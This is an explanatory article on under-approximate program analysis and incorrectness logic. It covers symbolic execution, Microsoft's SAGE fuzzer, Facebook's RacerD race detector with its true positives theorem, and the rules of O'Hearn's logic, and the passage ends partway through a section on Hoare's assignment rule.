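# Under-approximate reasoning and incorrectness logic: finding bugs without false alarms

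## What a bug report can guarantee

Under-approximate reasoning analyses software by considering only behaviour the program really has, though perhaps not all of it. People use it mainly to find bugs. Such an analysis can miss a failure, but any failure it reports can actually happen, provided that certain stated assumptions hold. Most of the theory of program verification developed around the opposite aim, proving that no failure can happen. Verification tools have the well-known drawback that when a proof fails, they raise an alarm that may be false.

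In 2020 the computer scientist Peter O'Hearn published incorrectness logic, a formal system for proving that a program has a bug rather than that it has none. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) credits it as the theory behind a group of bug finders. The underlying idea is much older, since anyone who has run a program, watched it crash and written down the input has reasoned under-approximately.

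### Too much behaviour, or too little

The state of a program at some moment is the content of its variables and memory. The states it can get into from a given set of inputs are its reachable states. A failure is a reachable state that breaks the specification, the statement of what the program must or must not do. There are usually far too many reachable states to list, and often infinitely many, so an analysis has to work with some description of them instead. An over-approximation describes a superset of the reachable states, containing every state the program can reach and possibly some it can't. An under-approximation describes a subset, containing only states the program can reach, and possibly not all of them.

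A program that computes an absolute value is enough to show the difference:

```
if x < 0 then x := -x
```

Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2023), in *A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic*, give the absolute-value function two inputs, −7 and 7, and the specification that the result must be greater than 0. Both inputs produce 7, which meets the specification. A common kind of over-approximate analysis keeps only the lowest and highest value for each variable. It replaces the two inputs with the interval from −7 to 7, which adds thirteen other integers, including 0. It then computes the interval from 0 to 7 for the result and warns that the result might not be positive. Neither of the actual inputs can produce 0, so the warning is a false positive.

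If the inputs also include 0, the bug is real, because 0 stays 0. The interval analysis gives the same warning as before, so a developer can't tell from the warning whether the bug is real. A tester who tries only −7 and 7 gets 7 both times. The set containing only 7 is an under-approximation of the true results, 0 and 7, so the tester misses the bug and reports nothing, which is a false negative.

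An over-approximation contains every bad state the program can reach, so if it contains none, the program is safe. It may also contain bad states the program can't reach, which cause false alarms. Any bad state in an under-approximation is real, but finding none proves very little, because the under-approximation may leave out reachable states. A better abstraction than intervals would avoid the false alarm in this example, but Bruni and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that every non-trivial abstraction causes at least one false alarm on some program.

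Over-approximation is still useful. Ascari and colleagues point to Astrée, an analyser that proves the absence of run-time errors in millions of lines of safety-critical C, which no amount of testing could do. The objection is more about how false alarms affect the people who use such tools. A false alarm is harmless in principle, while a missed violation can cause a catastrophe, but according to an article on soundness and completeness in Communications of the ACM, false alarms can be almost as bad in practice. Ascari and colleagues observe that professional programmers are wary of adopting tools that produce many of them.

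### Two meanings of "sound"

The word "sound" causes a lot of confusion because people use it both for an analysis that misses no bugs and for one that raises no false alarms. Verification researchers mostly use the first meaning. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (Xie, Naik and colleagues, 2005) defines a bug detector as sound if it can detect all errors of a certain class, which means it has no false negatives. In this sense, methods that run the program are "unsound almost by definition", since they depend on which test cases somebody thought of.

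Patrice Godefroid, then at Bell Laboratories, used "sound" in nearly the opposite sense in a position paper of the same year. Reid (2020) summarises the paper in reading notes that share its title, *The soundness of bugs is what matters*. In that summary, "sound bugs" are the ones that can actually occur, "unsound bugs" are false alarms, and testing matters because it finds sound bugs. The two papers shared the opening session of the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005). Godefroid did not always use the word this way. In *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar call an optimisation of a testing tool "sound" if it cannot cause the tool to miss bugs.

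Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens seems to diagnose the difficulty correctly in a set of lecture slides. An analysis is sound when everything it claims is true, but often the claim exists only in the user's mind. Soundness rules out false negatives if a list of warnings is taken to mean "there are no other bugs", and false positives if it is taken to mean "each of these is a bug". Even the claim that there are no other bugs usually comes with exceptions. A 2015 article in Communications of the ACM introduced the term "soundiness" for analyses that over-approximate most of a language but quietly treat its most dynamic features as if they did little or nothing. One such feature is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code.

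It is safer to state explicitly which guarantee an analysis provides. A true-positive guarantee is a theorem that every reported bug is real under stated assumptions. A verifier guarantees that there are no false negatives, so when it reports nothing, it has proved that there are no failures.

Xie and colleagues think there is no general answer to which guarantee a bug-finding tool should offer. They weigh the harm from missed errors against computing time and the time that users lose. They expect guarantees against missed errors to win where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. Elsewhere, they expect tools that miss some bugs to appear first and become more widely used.

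### What a search can settle

Arguing for proof, Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that one can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In a 1976 version, he allowed that testing can be "quite effective" at showing the presence of bugs. O'Hearn quotes this later version on the first page of his paper, and Bruni and Gori (2024) reproduce it in their lecture slides, *Program analysis*.

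Taken literally, the remark is too strong. Three tests are enough to check the absolute-value program completely when it has only three possible inputs. To make the remark exact, we need to consider a program with unbounded memory and infinitely many possible inputs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A search can run input 1 for one step, then inputs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then inputs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on. If input 5,000 makes the program fail at its two-millionth step, the search finds the failure in round two million. It eventually finds any error that some finite run reaches.

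No such procedure exists for confirming the absence of errors. Suppose an algorithm eventually confirmed every error-free program and never confirmed a faulty one. If we ran it alongside the search above, one of the two would always stop, so together they would decide whether any given program can reach an error. They would then also decide whether any given program finishes, because if we add a deliberate error after the last line of a program that has no errors of its own, the new program fails exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

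Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. This is why automatic verifiers over-approximate.

The asymmetry is about programs in general and does not rule out proving individual programs correct, as has been done for many. It also sets no limit on how long finding a bug takes, which may be longer than anyone can wait. Until the search stops, nobody can tell from it whether the program is correct or has a bug that the search hasn't reached. Because real computers have finite memory, an exhaustive check could in principle settle the question, but the number of states makes this practical only for tiny systems. The argument also covers only failures that appear at a definite step, which excludes a program that wrongly runs forever.

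The witness does carry over to practice. A sceptic can run the program on an input that crashes it, without knowing or trusting the tool that produced the input.

### Symbolic execution

Counting through inputs is hopeless as a practical method. Consider this program, where `x` and `y` are inputs:

```
if y = 2x then
    if x > y + 10 then
        error
```

A test that chooses 32-bit numbers at random has about a one in four billion chance of getting past the first line. Symbolic execution gets past it by treating the inputs as unknowns and solving for them. Cadar and Sen explain the technique in *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing* using a nearly identical program, which tests whether x = 2y. The steps are as follows:

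1. Give the inputs the symbolic values x₀ and y₀, standing for any numbers at all. Keep a path condition, a formula that says what must hold of the inputs for execution to have come this way. At the start it is simply "true".
2. At the first `if`, split in two. One copy of the execution continues with the path condition y₀ = 2x₀. The other continues with y₀ ≠ 2x₀, and ends without an error.
3. At the second `if`, split the first copy again. The branch that leads to the error has the path condition y₀ = 2x₀ and x₀ > y₀ + 10.
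4. Hand this condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values making a formula true. Substituting the first part into the second gives x₀ > 2x₀ + 10, and so x₀ < −10. The solver can pick x = −11, and then y = −22.
5. Run the real program on x = −11, y = −22. The first test passes, since −22 is twice −11. The second passes too, since −11 is greater than −12. The program reaches the error.

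The inequality describes every failing input, whereas a test case describes only one. It excludes x = −10 because the second test then compares −10 with −10 and the error does not occur.

The replay in step 5 is necessary because the solver works from a model of the program, and the model can be wrong. The algebra above assumes ordinary integers. In a language where 32-bit numbers wrap around on overflow, x = 1,073,741,824 doubles to −2,147,483,648, and with that value for y the program also reaches the error, even though x is far above −10. A solver working with ordinary integers would miss this input. It could also produce a value of y too large in magnitude for 32 bits to hold, in which case the replay would prevent a false report.

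A tool can miss bugs in several ways. Each `if` can double the number of paths, so thirty independent ones in a row give more than a billion, a problem called path explosion. Loops are worse because they can have infinitely many paths. Cadar and Sen give the example of a loop that reads numbers until one is zero or negative. It has a separate path for every possible count of positive numbers, so a tool has to impose some limit. If such a program fails only after a thousand positive numbers and the tool stops at a hundred, the tool will never report the failure. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still names path explosion, constraint solving and scalability as the limitations to weigh before using symbolic execution.

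Some constraints are also too hard for the solver. Modern tools handle this by running the program on concrete values at the same time and substituting those values into the expressions the solver cannot handle. In one of Cadar and Sen's variants, the program compares x with the remainder of y² divided by 50, which their imagined solver cannot handle. The current run has y = 7, so the tool replaces the expression with 49 and solves the trivial constraint x = 49. This lets the tool enter a path it could not otherwise have reached. But with y fixed at 7, the input leads to the error, and the tool never finds an input that passes the first test and fails the second.

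All these shortcuts drop paths, which doesn't endanger the true-positive guarantee, but dropping a condition along a path can break it. Suppose a tool dropped y = 2x in the example and kept only x > y + 10. The solver might return x = 0, y = −11, an input on which the program never reaches the second test.

### Whitebox fuzzing at Microsoft

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, means running a program on many modified inputs to try to make it crash. In its simplest form, the modifications are random. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008), in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, proposed using symbolic execution to choose the modifications, and built a tool called SAGE at Microsoft to do it. The targets were mostly parsers, the code that reads files such as images and documents, where an attacker can use a malicious file to exploit a memory error and take over the machine.

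SAGE runs the program on a well-formed file and records the processor instructions it executes. It treats each byte of the file as a symbolic variable. It then negates the conditions along the recorded path one at a time, keeping the conditions that came before, and uses the solver to look for a file that would send the program down the other branch. One recording can produce thousands of new test files. Bounimova and colleagues describe a sample run on a large Office application with a 47-kilobyte file, in which the program executed about 1.46 billion instructions. SAGE generated 25,958 constraints from them, and 2,980 had solutions and became new tests. SAGE runs the real program on every new file under a checker for memory errors. Its model of the processor was incomplete, and sometimes a file built to send the program down one path sent it down another. Such a divergence wastes a test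 and may hide a bug, but it cannot produce a false crash.

The best-documented case is a flaw in the Windows code that reads animated cursors, for which Microsoft issued an emergency patch in April 2007. A 2012 ACM Queue article by SAGE's developers cites Microsoft's account that extensive random fuzzing had missed the flaw and that existing static tools could not have found it without excessive false positives. SAGE started from an arbitrarily chosen cursor file, with no information about the format, and produced a crashing file after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests on one processor core. An outside researcher had already reported the flaw in December 2006, so the case is better read as a demonstration of SAGE than as a discovery.

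While still at an early stage, SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in shipped Windows applications (Godefroid, 2007, *Random Testing for Security*). By 2012 it had used over 400 machine-years of computing, and Bounimova and colleagues credit it with roughly one third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. SAGE usually ran last, so static analysis and random fuzzing had both missed those bugs.

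This is strong evidence that the method finds bugs other methods don't, although the figures come from the tool's own developers. The data are from production runs, not controlled experiments, and Microsoft did not let the developers publish the absolute number of crashes, so the figure of one third is a share of an unknown total. The search was also far from complete. In one session on about 200 programs, new kinds of crash were still appearing in bursts on days 13 and 21 of a 23-day run.

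SAGE repeated much of its computation because Windows applications share a lot of library code, and it explored that code again for each application. In one session it flipped 290,430 branches, of which only 3,360 were distinct. Bounimova and colleagues thought compositional testing could remedy this, since a tool would summarise each component once and reuse the summary wherever the component appears. They were still working out how to put it into production when they wrote.

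## RacerD: a race detector and its true positives theorem

RacerD, which Facebook released as open source in 2017, looks for data races, a kind of error in programs that do several things at once. It summarises each piece of code once and reuses the summary, as SAGE's developers had hoped to do. Unlike SAGE, it never runs the program, so a developer who receives a report has no crashing input to replay and has to rely on the analysis alone to trust the report.

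### Data races

A program can have several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. A data race occurs when two threads can access the same memory location at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and no lock forces them to take turns. A lock is a token that only one thread can hold at a time, so a second thread that tries to take it has to wait. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter whose value is 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one of the additions is lost.

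Because a race depends on timing, it may appear once in a million runs and be very hard to reproduce. Checking every possible order of events is also infeasible. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two threads of 40 instructions each. A tool that checked a billion interleavings per second would need more than 3.4 million years to cover them all.

### How RacerD finds a race

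RacerD analyzes each method on its own, as if only one thread existed, without examining interleavings. It records every access to shared memory in a summary. Each entry contains an access path, which is a variable followed by one or more fields, such as `d.dee` for the field `dee` of the object `d`. The entry also records whether the access is a read or a write, how many locks the thread holds at that point, which threads might run the code, and whether the object is so new that no other thread can access it yet.

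When one method calls another, RacerD adjusts the called method's summary instead of analyzing its body again. Sergey's *Compositional Static Race Detection at Scale, without False Positives* gives the example of a counter whose private method `set` writes to `this.mCount` without taking a lock. The summary of `set` contains one write with a lock count of 0. A public method `reset` takes a lock and then calls `set`, so the summary of `reset` contains the same write with a lock count of 1.

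RacerD then compares the summaries of a class's non-private methods in pairs. It also compares each method with itself, since two threads may call the same method. It reports a race if two accesses meet all of these conditions:

- They use the same access path.
- At least one is a write.
- At least one happens without a lock.
- At least one can run on a thread other than the main one.
- Neither touches memory that only one thread can reach.

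Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, illustrate this with a small Java class:

```
@ThreadSafe
public class Dodo {
    private Dodo dee;

    public void zap(Dodo d) {
        synchronized (this) {
            System.out.println(d.dee);
        }
    }

    public void zup(Dodo d) {
        d.dee = new Dodo();
    }
}
```

RacerD checks the class because it is annotated `@ThreadSafe`, which is the programmer's claim that several threads can use it at once. The summary of `zap` contains a read of `d.dee` with one lock held, because `synchronized (this)` locks the object whose method the thread is running. The summary of `zup` contains a write to `d.dee` with no lock held. Both parameters have the type `Dodo`, so RacerD assumes that callers may pass the same object to both methods, and it reports a race. The report is correct, because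 the lock in `zap` blocks only threads that also try to acquire it, and `zup` never does.

If the programmer adds the same `synchronized (this)` block to `zup`, both accesses have a lock count of 1 and RacerD no longer reports a race. This is correct as long as both threads call methods of the same `Dodo`. But if one thread calls `zap` on one `Dodo` while another calls `zup` on a second, and both pass the same `d`, they hold different locks and could still race. RacerD would miss this race because it counts locks without recording which ones they are.

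### Why Facebook accepted missed races

According to Blackshear and colleagues, the project began in early 2016 with the opposite goal, proving programs free of data races, and the team expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Later that year, Facebook's Android engineers heard about the work and asked for help. They wanted to move part of the News Feed from one thread to several, but its hundreds of classes had not been written with concurrency in mind.

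These engineers couldn't wait for a proof and needed a tool that could follow races through long chains of method calls without anyone first annotating which lock protects which data. It also had to respond to changes within 15 minutes in a codebase of millions of lines. The team dropped the requirement to find every race and aimed for "high signal", meaning reports that developers find useful and act on.

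Facebook already had evidence that timing affects whether developers act on reports. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* (O'Hearn, 2023) describes two ways the company delivered reports in 2014 from Infer, the static analysis platform that includes RacerD. The fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers fixed, was about 0% when Infer ran in batches on code already merged, and about 70% when the same analysis commented on changes under review. Because the analysis was the same both times, this is an argument for fast reports more than for avoiding false alarms. It also helps explain why the team ruled out slower, more precise methods. RacerD took about 130 minutes to analyse the whole Facebook Android app, but it handled more than half of all code changes in under 12 minutes, including build time.

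The team tried to catch more races. Sam Blackshear wrote an escape analysis, which detects when a method creates an object and then leaks it to another thread. RacerD normally treats such an object as private to the method and so misses any race on it. Nikos Gorogiannis wrote a simple alias analysis to find races between paths that look different but refer to the same memory location, such as `a.f` and `b.f` when `a` and `b` are the same object. Both analyses would have reduced the number of missed races, but they raised too many false alarms, and neither went into production. Blackshear and colleagues think that a better escape analysis could still fit into RacerD.

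### What happened in production

Before the code reached users, developers addressed more than 2,500 issues that RacerD had flagged. Blackshear and colleagues explain that some of the fixes changed how the program behaves, while others only added annotations documenting which threads may run the code. There were hundreds of each kind. Gorogiannis and colleagues describe all of these as 2,500 fixed data races, which seems a little too strong, because there may never have been a race where an annotation was enough.

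The move to several threads succeeded, and scrolling performance in the News Feed improved by more than 5%. One of the Android engineers, Benjamin Jaeger, said that without Infer, multithreading in News Feed "would not have been tenable".

RacerD's fix rate over six months was 50%, counting only issues that developers fixed within the same code change. The other half may include real races, because a developer may fix a race in a later change, or the cause may lie in another team's code. To estimate how often this happens, Blackshear and colleagues looked at another Facebook checker, which finds values that a program stores but never uses. In theory that checker raises no false alarms, yet its fix rate was only 70%. If about 30% of RacerD's reports also went unfixed for reasons unrelated to accuracy, roughly 20% remain as possible false alarms.

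They present this figure as a guess. They suspect the true figure is lower, and the ignored reports they sampled were consistent with the estimate. They also think nobody can really measure the rate in a deployment this large, because sometimes neither the programmer nor the reviewer can tell after hours of work whether a report is true.

They knew of only three races that RacerD had missed during the migration, all because of programming errors in RacerD that they later fixed. This surprised them, because it is easy to construct races that RacerD misses by design. They acknowledge that other races may have gone unnoticed, which seems quite possible because races are so hard to reproduce.

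The best comparison with over-approximation is a test against Chord, a race detector from 2006 that aims to miss no races, apart from those involving a few language features. On each of eight Java programs, RacerD raised less than a third as many alarms as Chord. On the largest, with about 176,000 lines, RacerD took 21.5 seconds and Chord took 1 hour 47 minutes. RacerD's developers checked the reports by hand for two of the programs. On one, a tool for downloading web pages, 6 of Chord's 30 alarms were real. RacerD found those 6 races and 3 others, with no false alarms. On the other, all 13 of RacerD's reports were real, though it left out a group of apparently harmless races that Chord had reported. This is weak evidence, because the two programs are small and RacerD's own developers judged the reports, but it suggests that a tool can raise far fewer alarms without missing many of the races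 that matter.

RacerD is still maintained, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, probably still runs it. According to Infer's website, Meta runs Infer on every code change to Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, and data races are among the errors Infer can detect. In Infer 1.3.0, the developers removed two older checkers and marked five others for possible removal, but they kept RacerD and made part of it safe to run on several processor cores. That version uses release 21 of the LLVM compiler tools, which came out in August 2025, so the maintenance is recent. However, VMCAI's *Current State of the Industrial-Strength Infer Static Analysis Platform* (2026), a keynote abstract, gives null pointer errors, resource leaks and memory safety as examples of what Infer finds, and leaves out data races.

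### The true positives theorem

When RacerD went into production, nobody had proved anything about its reports. It misses races, so it doesn't satisfy the usual theorem for a verifier, and it doesn't satisfy the opposite theorem either because it can raise false alarms, mainly because it ignores conditions. If a write comes after `if (debug)`, and `debug` is always false, the write never happens, but RacerD still adds it to the summary.

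Gorogiannis and colleagues considered two ways to repair this. RacerD could keep a path condition for every path, as symbolic execution does, but path explosion would make it too slow for code review. Or it could keep only the accesses that happen on every branch, but it would then miss a great many real races. They decided to leave the treatment of conditions alone and ask under what assumptions every report would be true. The main assumptions they arrived at are these:

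- **Conditions are coin tosses.** At every `if` and every loop, the program may go either way.
- **There is no recursion.** No method calls itself, directly or through other methods.
- **Locking is simple.** Two threads share a single lock, and any block or method that takes the lock also releases it.

The programming language in the theorem is also much simpler than Java, with only one class and no global variables.

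The coin tosses matter most. They reflect a belief that Facebook's code mostly uses coarse-grained locking, where programmers put a lock around a whole section of code rather than rely on a carefully chosen condition to keep two threads apart. Facebook's Litho library, which draws user interfaces, does use such conditions, and RacerD can raise false alarms on it. The Android engineers had advised the team to concentrate on the coarse-grained code that makes up most of their products. The assumption therefore rests on engineers' experience, and the paper gives no measurement of how often product code violates it.

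The reason for excluding recursion is different. If a method calls itself forever, nothing after that call ever runs, so any race reported there is false. Gorogiannis and colleagues would attribute such a report to a failure to detect the endless recursion, which they consider a separate problem from detecting races. Loops don't cause this problem because a nondeterministic choice decides whether each loop continues, so execution can always leave it.

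Even with these assumptions, they couldn't prove the theorem for RacerD itself. The obstacle was that a path can change where it leads while a method is running. Suppose `Dodo` had a third method, similar to one in their paper:

```
public void zip(Dodo d) {
    d = new Dodo();
    d.dee = new Dodo();
}
```

This method writes to `d.dee` without a lock, but by then `d` is a new object that no other thread can see, so there is no race with `zap`. RacerD recognises this case because it tracks newly created objects, but a general proof needed a stricter condition, which Gorogiannis and colleagues call stability. A path is stable in a method if the method never reads or assigns any earlier part of it. The earlier part of `d.dee` is `d`, so the path is unstable in `zip`, which assigns to `d`, and stable in `zup`, which does not read or assign `d` on its own. Gorogiannis and colleagues built a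 variant of RacerD, called RacerDX, that reports only races on stable paths.

The theorem is about an idealised version of RacerDX. It considers two methods whose summaries contain accesses through the same sequence of fields, at least one of them a write. L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of locks held at the two accesses. If both paths are stable and L₁ + L₂ ≤ 1, then the two methods race under some order of execution from some starting state. For `zap` and `zup` the sum is 1 + 0, so the theorem applies.

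The proof works by building the racy execution from the summaries:

1. Show that every access in a summary can really happen. Since each condition is a coin toss, some run of the method takes exactly the branches that lead to the access.
2. Set up the memory so that the path leads both methods to the same location and nothing else points into it. For `Dodo`, two threads call `zap` and `zup` on the same object and pass the same `d`.
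3. Choose the method that holds no lock at its access, here `zup`. Run it until just before the write to `d.dee`, and pause it.
4. Run `zap` until just before it reads `d.dee`. It can take the lock, because the paused thread isn't holding it.
5. Use stability to show that neither run has changed where the path leads. Both threads are now about to access the same location, and one of them is about to write to it, which is a race.

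The proof guarantees that such an execution exists, but the tool doesn't produce one for the developer to replay. RacerD's reports give the chain of method calls that leads to each access, and the developer has to work out the rest of the execution.

### An under-approximation of an over-approximation

Gorogiannis and colleagues describe their result as an under-approximation of an over-approximation. Replacing every condition with a coin toss gives a new program that over-approximates the original. The idealised RacerDX reports an under-approximation of the new program's races.

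A report can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be a false alarm for the program the developer wrote. For example, the coin-toss program can execute the write after `if (debug)`, so a race on that write is real there, but the original program never reaches it. The true-positive guarantee is useful for the original program only to the extent that conditions rarely prevent races.

Most static analyses with a theorem combine the two steps in the opposite order. The "soundy" analyses described earlier, for example, first set some language features aside and then over-approximate the rest. In O'Hearn's later summary, the RacerD theorem has a third step, because excluding recursive programs is an under-approximation that comes before the other two.

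### Does the theorem explain RacerD?

The theorem is false for RacerD, the tool Facebook used. To find out how much this matters, Gorogiannis and colleagues ran RacerD and RacerDX on six open-source Java projects of between 25,000 and 273,000 lines. The two tools took about the same time, and RacerDX reported no race that RacerD did not. Excluding one project with only two reports, RacerDX made between 10% and 57% fewer reports than RacerD. On the emulator avrora, for example, it made 92 reports, compared with RacerD's 143.

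They then examined a sample of the reports that RacerDX had dropped because of the restriction that made the proof possible, and every one was a true positive. Many of the losses had mundane causes. For instance, when a Java method creates an object of an inner class, the compiler implicitly passes a reference to the outer object, and RacerDX then treats every path that starts from the outer object as unstable.

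The implementation of RacerDX also differs from the version the theorem covers, since it has to handle global variables, inheritance and other features of Java that the idealised language leaves out. The theorem partly explains why RacerD works, because on most of the projects the majority of RacerD's reports pass the stricter test. It can't explain why the remaining reports were so accurate.

Gorogiannis and colleagues reply that they see the theorem mainly as a way for designers to understand an analysis and decide how to develop it, rather than as a guarantee for programmers. RacerD's developers used it this way. After learning of the theorem, they made RacerD assume that if only one thread can reach an object, only that thread can reach anything inside it. The assumption usually holds in practice, and it makes sense in a tool that tries to avoid false alarms. It would be a mistake in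 a tool that has to find every race, because the object may contain something that other threads share.

They also argue that if Facebook had deployed RacerDX from the start, it would have found thousands of bugs. If the losses on the open-source projects carried over to Facebook's code, 2,500 issues would have shrunk to between about 1,100 and 2,250. "Thousands" is therefore a little high, but they seem right that a tool much like RacerD could have had a true positives theorem and still been very useful.

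The theorem was guiding the design of new analysers at Facebook by the time the paper appeared. Pulse-X, a tool for finding memory errors, and concurrent incorrectness separation logic later provided similar guarantees. Gorogiannis and colleagues chose not to turn their result into a general theory because they didn't want to generalise from so few examples. Their proof covers one idealised analyser and one kind of bug, so a tool for another kind of bug would need a new proof.

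## Incorrectness logic

Incorrectness logic is more general than the theorem for RacerDX. It is a set of rules for working out which states a program can reach, and O'Hearn proved that the rules lead only to true conclusions. An analyser that reports only errors derived from these rules therefore has a true-positive guarantee. Its designers still have to show that it follows the rules, but they don't need a new theory for each kind of bug.

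O'Hearn modelled the logic on one that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct. O'Hearn's paper, *Incorrectness logic*, presents the two as counterparts. They share most of their notation, and nearly all their differences come from reversing a single inclusion.

### Two kinds of triple

Hoare logic uses triples of the form `{P} c {Q}`, where c is a piece of code and P and Q are conditions on the program state. A triple is true if, whenever c starts in a state that satisfies the precondition P and finishes, the final state satisfies the postcondition Q. The postcondition therefore includes all the reachable final states and may include others, which makes it an over-approximation.

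O'Hearn writes `[P] c [Q]` and calls P the presumption and Q the result. This triple is true if every state that satisfies Q is reachable by running c from some state that satisfies P. The result contains only reachable final states and may leave some out, so it is an under-approximation.

To write both definitions in first-order logic, let T(s, s′) mean that c, started in state s, can finish in state s′:

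```
{P} c {Q}    for all s and s′: if P(s) and T(s, s′), then Q(s′)

[P] c [Q]    for all s′: if Q(s′), then there is an s
             such that P(s) and T(s, s′)
```

Bruni and Gori use the program `if x is even then y := 42`, where y starts at 0, to show that the two kinds of triple are independent.

| Start | End | Hoare triple | Incorrectness triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | y = 42 | false | false |
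| y = 0 | y = 42 and x is even | false | true |
| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 | true | false |
| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 and x is even | true | true |

In the first two rows the Hoare triple is false because an odd x leaves y at 0. The incorrectness triple is false whenever the end condition is just y = 42, because that condition includes the state x = 1, y = 42, which the program can't produce. Adding "x is even" removes all such states. In the last row the end condition describes the reachable states exactly, so both triples are true.

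The words "there is an s" make the presumption weaker than it may look. If c is the absolute-value program, `[true] c [x = 0]` is true, although only one of the infinitely many starting states ends in x = 0. Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* that a triple with the presumption `true` shows that a bug is reachable but not how to reach it. The triple `[x = 0] c [x = 0]` would be far more useful to a developer, since its presumption is practically a test case.

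The two triples also differ on code that never finishes. Such code has no final states, so every Hoare triple about it is true, even one whose postcondition no state can satisfy. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) distinguishes this reading, called partial correctness, from total correctness, which also requires the code to finish. An incorrectness triple guarantees that at least one run finishes, if some state satisfies its result. Expressing that a program wrongly runs forever requires a different kind of triple.

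Koutavas and de Vries had studied these triples before O'Hearn, under an equivalent definition, in *Reverse Hoare Logic* (2011), as a way to specify randomised algorithms. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) gives the example of a program meant to set x to a random integer from 0 to 9. The Hoare triple with the postcondition 0 ≤ x ≤ 9 would be true even if the program always chose 4, whereas the incorrectness triple with the same postcondition is true only if all ten numbers can come up. This incorrectness triple describes something the programmer wants, and Verbeek and colleagues reasonably conclude that the name "incorrectness logic" doesn't cover all the logic's uses.

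It was O'Hearn's version that, according to Bruni, Gori and Raad (2025), in *U-Turn*, renewed interest in analyses that detect errors rather than prove their absence. He added a label to the result to record how the code ended, `ok` for a normal finish and `er` for an error. Le (2023) gives two small examples in the lecture slides *Incorrectness Logic and Underapproximation*:

```
[x = 2]  x := x + 1       [ok: x = 3]
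[x = 2]  assert(x > 3)    [er: x = 2]
```

The assertion fails because 2 is not greater than 3, and the state when it fails is still x = 2. In the first-order definition, the labels split T into two relations, one for runs that finish normally and one for runs that end in an error.

### The rules

Programs in the logic are built from simple commands. The program c₁; c₂ runs c₁ and then c₂, while c₁ + c₂ runs one of the two, chosen nondeterministically. The program c⋆ runs c any number of times, including zero, and the test b? lets a run continue only if b holds. These constructs are enough to express ordinary code, with `if b then c` written as (b?; c) + (not b)? and `while b do c` as (b?; c)⋆; (not b)?.

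The logic handles assignment with an axiom due to Robert Floyd, in which ∃ means "there is" and P[x′/x] means P with x′ written in place of x:

```
[P]  x := a  [ok: ∃x′. P[x′/x] and x = a[x′/x]]
```

Here x′ is the old value of x, which the assignment overwrites. If x starts at 2 and the command is x := x + 1, the postcondition is that some x′ satisfies x′ = 2 and x = x′ + 1, which simplifies to x = 3. The axiom describes the final states exactly, so it works equally well for over-approximation and under-approximation.

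Two more axioms cover tests and errors. A test adds its condition to what held before, so `[P] b? [ok: P and b]` is always true. The command `error()` stops the program and leaves the state unchanged, so `[P] error() [er: P]` is always true.

The remaining rules build larger triples from smaller ones. In the list below, ε stands for either label:

```
Sequence      from [P] c₁ [ok: R] and [R] c₂ [ε: Q]
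              infer [P] c₁; c₂ [ε: Q]

Early exit    from [P] c₁ [er: Q]
              infer [P] c₁; c₂ [er: Q]

Choice        from [P] c₁ [ε: Q] or from [P] c₂ [ε: Q]
              infer [P] c₁ + c₂ [ε: Q]

Zero rounds   [P] c⋆ [ok: P]

Unrolling     from [P] c⋆; c [ε: Q]
              infer [P] c⋆ [ε: Q]

Backwards     from [P(n)] c [ok: P(n+1)] for every n ≥ 0
variant       infer [P(0)] c⋆ [ok: ∃n ≥ 0. P(n)]

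Consequence   from P′ ⇒ P, [P′] c [ε: Q′] and Q ⇒ Q′
              infer [P] c [ε: Q]
```

Running command c₁ and then command c₂ requires two rules because an error stops execution. If c₁ finishes normally, c₂ starts from the state where c₁ stopped. If c₁ ends in an error, c₂ never runs, and the whole sequence ends in that error.

Incorrectness logic differs from Hoare logic in its choice rule. A Hoare proof about c₁ + c₂ must cover both branches, since either could break the postcondition. An incorrectness proof only has to cover the branch that contains the bug, however complicated the other branch is.

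Hoare logic handles a loop with an invariant, a condition that every round preserves, and finding a good invariant is often the hardest part of a correctness proof. In incorrectness logic, an analyser can unroll the loop a few times and stop. An invariant wouldn't help much, because if each round takes P back to P, all that follows is `[P] c⋆ [ok: P]`, which the zero-rounds rule already gives for any P. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* notes that invariants provide a complete method for over-approximation but not for under-approximation.

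The backwards variant rule handles results that a loop takes many rounds to reach. It needs a family of conditions P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, such that one round of the loop can reach every state in P(n+1) from some state in P(n). The loop can then reach every state in P(n) from some state in P(0) in n rounds. For any state in P(5), for example, the premise gives a state in P(4) that leads to it, then a state in P(3) that leads to that one, and so on back to P(0). The number n falls as the loop runs backwards, unlike the measure in an ordinary termination proof, which falls as the loop runs forwards.

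The consequence rule lets a proof weaken the presumption and shrink the result. Shrinking the result is safe because every state left in it is still reachable. In Hoare's logic the implications are reversed, so a proof may narrow the precondition and enlarge the postcondition, which is safe because the larger postcondition still contains all the reachable states.

### Two rules that no longer work

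Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition. For `Q` to hold after `x := a`, `Q` with every `x` replaced by `a` must hold before it. If `Q` is `x = y` and the command is `x := 42`, the precondition is `42 = y`, which gives the Hoare triple `{y = 42} x := 42 {x = y}`. The triple is true because `x` and `y` both equal 42 at the end.

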